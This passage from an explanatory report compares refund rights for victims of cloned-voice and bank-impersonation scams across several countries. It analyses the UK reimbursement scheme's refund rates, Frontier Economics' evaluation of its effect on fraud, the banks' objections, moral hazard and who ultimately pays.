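The table covers four ways a woman could lose £12,000, or the equivalent in another currency. In the first two, she hears a clone of her daughter's voice and either transfers the money to another bank in the same country or gives cash to a courier. In the third, a caller pretends to be from her bank and she makes the transfer herself. In the fourth, a fraudster rings her bank and impersonates her with a clone of her own voice.

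| Where she banks | Cloned daughter, domestic transfer | Cloned daughter, cash to courier | False bank call, domestic transfer | False customer call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £11,900 to £12,000, unless she was grossly negligent | Nothing under the scheme | £11,900 to £12,000, unless she was grossly negligent | £12,000 |
| EU, late 2026 | No general right | No right | No general right | Full refund |
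| EU, once the Payment Services Regulation applies | No refund right for impersonation; possible claim if the bank failed in its duties | No right | Full refund if she reports promptly and was not grossly negligent | Full refund |
| United States | No right | No right | No legal right; possible refund if she used Zelle | Refund if Regulation E applies; otherwise it depends on the bank's security procedure |
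| Singapore | No right | No right | No right | Depends on whether the bank or the customer was at fault |
| Australia | No automatic refund; possible compensation if a firm broke its duties | Compensation unlikely | No automatic refund; possible compensation if a firm broke its duties | Full refund if she did not contribute to the loss |

In the first British case, if the woman's bank deducts the full excess, it pays her £11,900 and then recovers £5,950 from the bank that received the money. If she had instead withdrawn the money in cash and given it to a courier, she would lose all of it unless she persuaded the Financial Ombudsman Service that branch staff had ignored obvious warning signs.

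A refund rule like Britain's would therefore not have helped Sharon Brightwell, who paid in cash, or Deborah Del Mastro, who wired her money to Mexico. Of the calls described earlier in which a scammer posed as a relative, only the one in Kolkata seems to have led to a domestic bank transfer.

### What the 88 per cent counts

British firms refunded £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money in eligible claims, over the first 18 months of the scheme, according to figures the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) published on 30 July. That percentage covers only eligible claims, so a scam victim does not necessarily have an 88 per cent chance of a refund.

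The 88 per cent figure covers only claims that firms have already judged to qualify. Firms accepted about 188,000 of 269,000 claims in the first year. By March 2026 they had accepted 301,500 of about 438,300, rejecting nearly a third. Many of the rejected claims will have been complaints about genuine traders, which the scheme was not meant to cover. But the figure also leaves out claims that firms wrongly rejected, so it cannot show how often that happens.

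For eligible claims, the figure slightly understates how well firms follow the rules, because the total lost includes the excess and sums above the cap, which firms do not have to pay. The Payment Systems Regulator's announcement about the evaluation gives 97 per cent for claims in scope, presumably after leaving out these amounts.

| Source and period | Share refunded | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
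| Payment Systems Regulator, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% | Money in claims that firms judged eligible |
| Frontier Economics, after the rule began | 65% | All confirmed scam losses over Faster Payments, eligible or not |
| UK Finance, 2025 | 64% (£320 million of £500 million) | Losses from personal accounts, including payments abroad |
| UK Finance, first half of 2026 | 65% (£205.7 million of £316 million) | All authorised payments to fraudsters, including by businesses |

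Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reported the last of these figures. The £316 million lost in six months and the £316 million refunded in 18 months match by coincidence. About two-thirds is the better guide for someone who has just sent money to a fraudster and doesn't yet know whether the claim qualifies.

Refund rates vary widely around that average. Frontier Economics found that former members of the voluntary code refunded 48 to 94 per cent of their customers' scam losses, and other firms 21 to 45 per cent. Some of the spread comes from how firms record claims, and some from how much money their customers send to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the scheme doesn't cover. Firms also make different decisions. One refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, while others never refused a claim for that reason. Firms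 classed between 2 and 38 per cent of claimants as vulnerable. Those outside the old code applied the excess in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent at former members.

The regulator has promised to consult before the end of 2026 on applying the rules more consistently. Until that has an effect, a customer whose bank refuses a claim has good reason to complain. Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service equalled 4 to 13 per cent of claims at four firms outside the old code, compared with 1 to 2 per cent at most firms.

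None of these figures is specific to calls in which a scammer impersonates a relative. The average refund on an eligible claim is about £1,050, because most claims are for goods that never arrived. A £12,000 loss to a cloned voice is an unusual claim, and nobody has published how often firms refund losses like that.

### Whether refunds reduced fraud

The refund rule was also meant to prevent fraud, by making it cheaper for firms to stop a scam than to pay for it. Receiving firms had previously borne little of the loss, so the rule gave them their first strong financial reason to look for criminals among their own account holders. Frontier Economics' evaluation, published on 1 July 2026, examined whether this worked.

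Frontier Economics compared the nine months from April to December 2023 with the year from October 2024. It left out the months between, when firms already knew the final rules and might have been preparing. The trend figures are scaled up to the whole market from 19 firms that handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments. The researchers dated each scam by the day the victim paid, and counted only those reported within six months, so that recent and older scams had the same time to come to light. Scams reported within six months accounted for about 80 per cent of reported losses in the earlier period.

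Because losses peak every summer, Frontier Economics used a regression that allowed for the season. In simplified form,

$$L_t = a + b\,P_t + \sum_{m} c_m S_{m,t} + e_t$$

where $L_t$ is the money lost in month $t$, $P_t$ is 1 after the rule began and 0 before, $S_{m,t}$ is 1 if month $t$ falls in calendar month $m$ (June, July, August or September), and $e_t$ is unexplained variation. The coefficient $b$ measures the change once the summer peak has been removed. It came out at roughly £6 million a month, or £73 million a year, a fall of about 21 per cent. Measured against the total value of Faster Payments, losses fell further, from £181 to £116 in every £1 million sent.

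The regression shows that losses were lower after October 2024, but it cannot show that the rule caused the drop, because the rule applied to every firm on the same day and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics instead looked at whether losses fell most at the firms whose incentives the rule had changed most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. Interviews also suggested that the rule had an effect. One firm outside the old code said that the prospect of refunds had led its chief executive to order a review of its controls, and that its losses were then about half what it had forecast.

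The refund rule very likely caused part of the fall, but nobody can say how much, because this pattern has other possible causes. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next, whatever the rules. Payee-name checks also reached many smaller firms in October 2023 and October 2024, and the power to delay suspicious payments began in the same month as the refund rule. Frontier Economics thinks most of the benefit of name checks came earlier, because the largest banks already had them. But the biggest improvements tended to be at firms outside the old code, and some of these probably introduced the checks late.

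Some fraud also seems to have moved to payments that the scheme does not cover. Losses from transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Payments to fraudsters through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule.

| Effect per year | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses that victims reported within six months | £73 million |
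| Further fall, if scams reported later followed the same trend | £18 million |
| Rise in losses abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −£39 million |
| Extra costs to firms, apart from refunds | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| Net effect | −£4 million to £8 million |

Frontier Economics thinks the true result is better than this because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, which is plausible but unproven. On the measured figures alone, the savings from prevented fraud roughly covered the scheme's costs. Its clearer achievement was moving losses from victims to firms. Victims gained about £39 million a year from higher refunds, on top of £34 million in losses they would otherwise have borne.

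### The banks' objections

UK Finance (2026) rejects the conclusion that fraud fell. In a statement on the day the evaluation appeared, it said its own figures showed that losses from authorised payments rose by 19 per cent in 2025. It counts a scam when a firm closes the claim. It argued that counting scams by the date of payment misses victims of investment and romance fraud who have not yet realised what happened. Victims of romance fraud make 9.7 payments on average before discovering the fraud.

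This is a sound objection to any claim about fraud as a whole. Frontier Economics accepts that it cannot yet judge the slowest scams, and its extra £18 million is only an assumption about them. The two datasets largely agree when investment scams are excluded and claims are counted by the date the victim made them.

The objection is much weaker for calls that impersonate a relative. Victims usually learn the truth within hours, so a six-month window would cover nearly all reported cases. UK Finance's own count also shows impersonation losses falling by 12 per cent in 2025, according to City AM. However, neither source separates impersonation of relatives from impersonation of banks and the police, so the overall fall could hide a rise in cloned-relative calls.

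More recent figures are less encouraging. UK Finance recorded 22 per cent higher losses from authorised payments in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. In the regulator's narrower data, firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the scheme began, against a quarterly average of £62.4 million over the year to March. Both series count closed claims, so some of the payments were made before these periods. Even so, the evaluation's 21 per cent covers one year, and part of that gain may since have been lost.

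### Do refunds make people careless?

Critics of compulsory refunds argue that people who expect their money back will take less care. Economists call this moral hazard. It could also include customers inventing scams to claim refunds.

So far there is little evidence that firms are rejecting many claims by blaming the customer, or that the rule has encouraged carelessness or false claims. Over the 18 months, firms rejected 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and in the first quarter of 2026 they rejected 2 per cent for that reason. Confirmed false claims made up 0.2 per cent of the total. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700 after the rule began, whereas widespread carelessness would have increased it.

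The rejection rate is weak evidence, though. Firms told Frontier Economics that they found the exception for careless customers hard to use even when they believed it applied, so the rate partly reflects what they can prove. A few also suspected that invented claims had risen but could not demonstrate it. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value purchase and advance-fee scams, where a buyer might plausibly take a chance on a doubtful seller because the bank would cover the loss.

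Public awareness provides better evidence. In a January 2025 survey, three months after the rule began, only 24 per cent of consumers had heard of the policy, and people who have never heard of a refund cannot be relying on it. Research published by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025) found that about half of the victims who got no money back had never asked, mostly because they did not know they could. Awareness may have grown since the survey. But if the 24 per cent who knew had all become a tenth more likely to fall for a scam, the total would have risen by only 2.4 per cent, too little to detect among the changes that Frontier Economics measured. The data therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one.

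The £100 excess discourages carelessness on small purchases, where people are most likely to be careless. A shopper who risks £150 on a suspicious listing would lose two-thirds of it even after a refund. The excess is less than 1 per cent of a £12,000 transfer, but a mother who believes her daughter is in a police cell is not thinking about her refund rights. A refund also does not remove the distress or shame, and 85 per cent of victims in the regulator's survey reported long-term effects.

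For families, the bigger practical problem is that some victims don't claim. Someone helping a British victim should make sure she explicitly asks for a refund, even if she feels the loss was her own fault.

### Who pays in the end

British firms recover only about 16 per cent of the money in eligible claims, and the sending and receiving firms share the rest. Their total refund bill has not risen since 2023, because they now refund a larger share of a smaller loss, but some firms pay more and others less. The change ranged from a saving of £14 million a year at one firm to an extra £18 million at another. One firm's increase equalled 2.6 per cent of its revenue, which could discourage small firms from competing with the big banks.

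Firms presumably recover these costs from their customers and shareholders, though nobody has traced how. Refunds in the year to March 2026 came to £249.6 million. Adding about £50 million of extra costs brings the total to roughly £5.50 a year for each British adult, if customers bore all of it. The scheme works like compulsory insurance with a small premium, but it covers only money lost through certain kinds of transfer.

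The banks' main complaint is that other industries pay nothing. "Only the banking sector reimburses victims," said Ruth Ray, UK Finance's head of economic crime. UK Finance wants technology and telephone companies to contribute to the cost of preventing fraud. In the first half of 2026, frauds that began with a call or text made up 16 per cent of cases but a third of the money lost, or about £4,700 a case, compared with £1,300 for frauds that began online.

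The new European rules will let banks that have refunded a customer claim from an online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up. This right would not extend to claims against a telephone company that carried a cloned-voice call. Singapore's framework can make telephone companies pay, but only over scam text messages. Australia's has the widest reach, because it gives telephone companies duties of their own.

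British victims bore about £110 million of the losses from authorised payments in the first half of 2026, not counting cash they handed to couriers.
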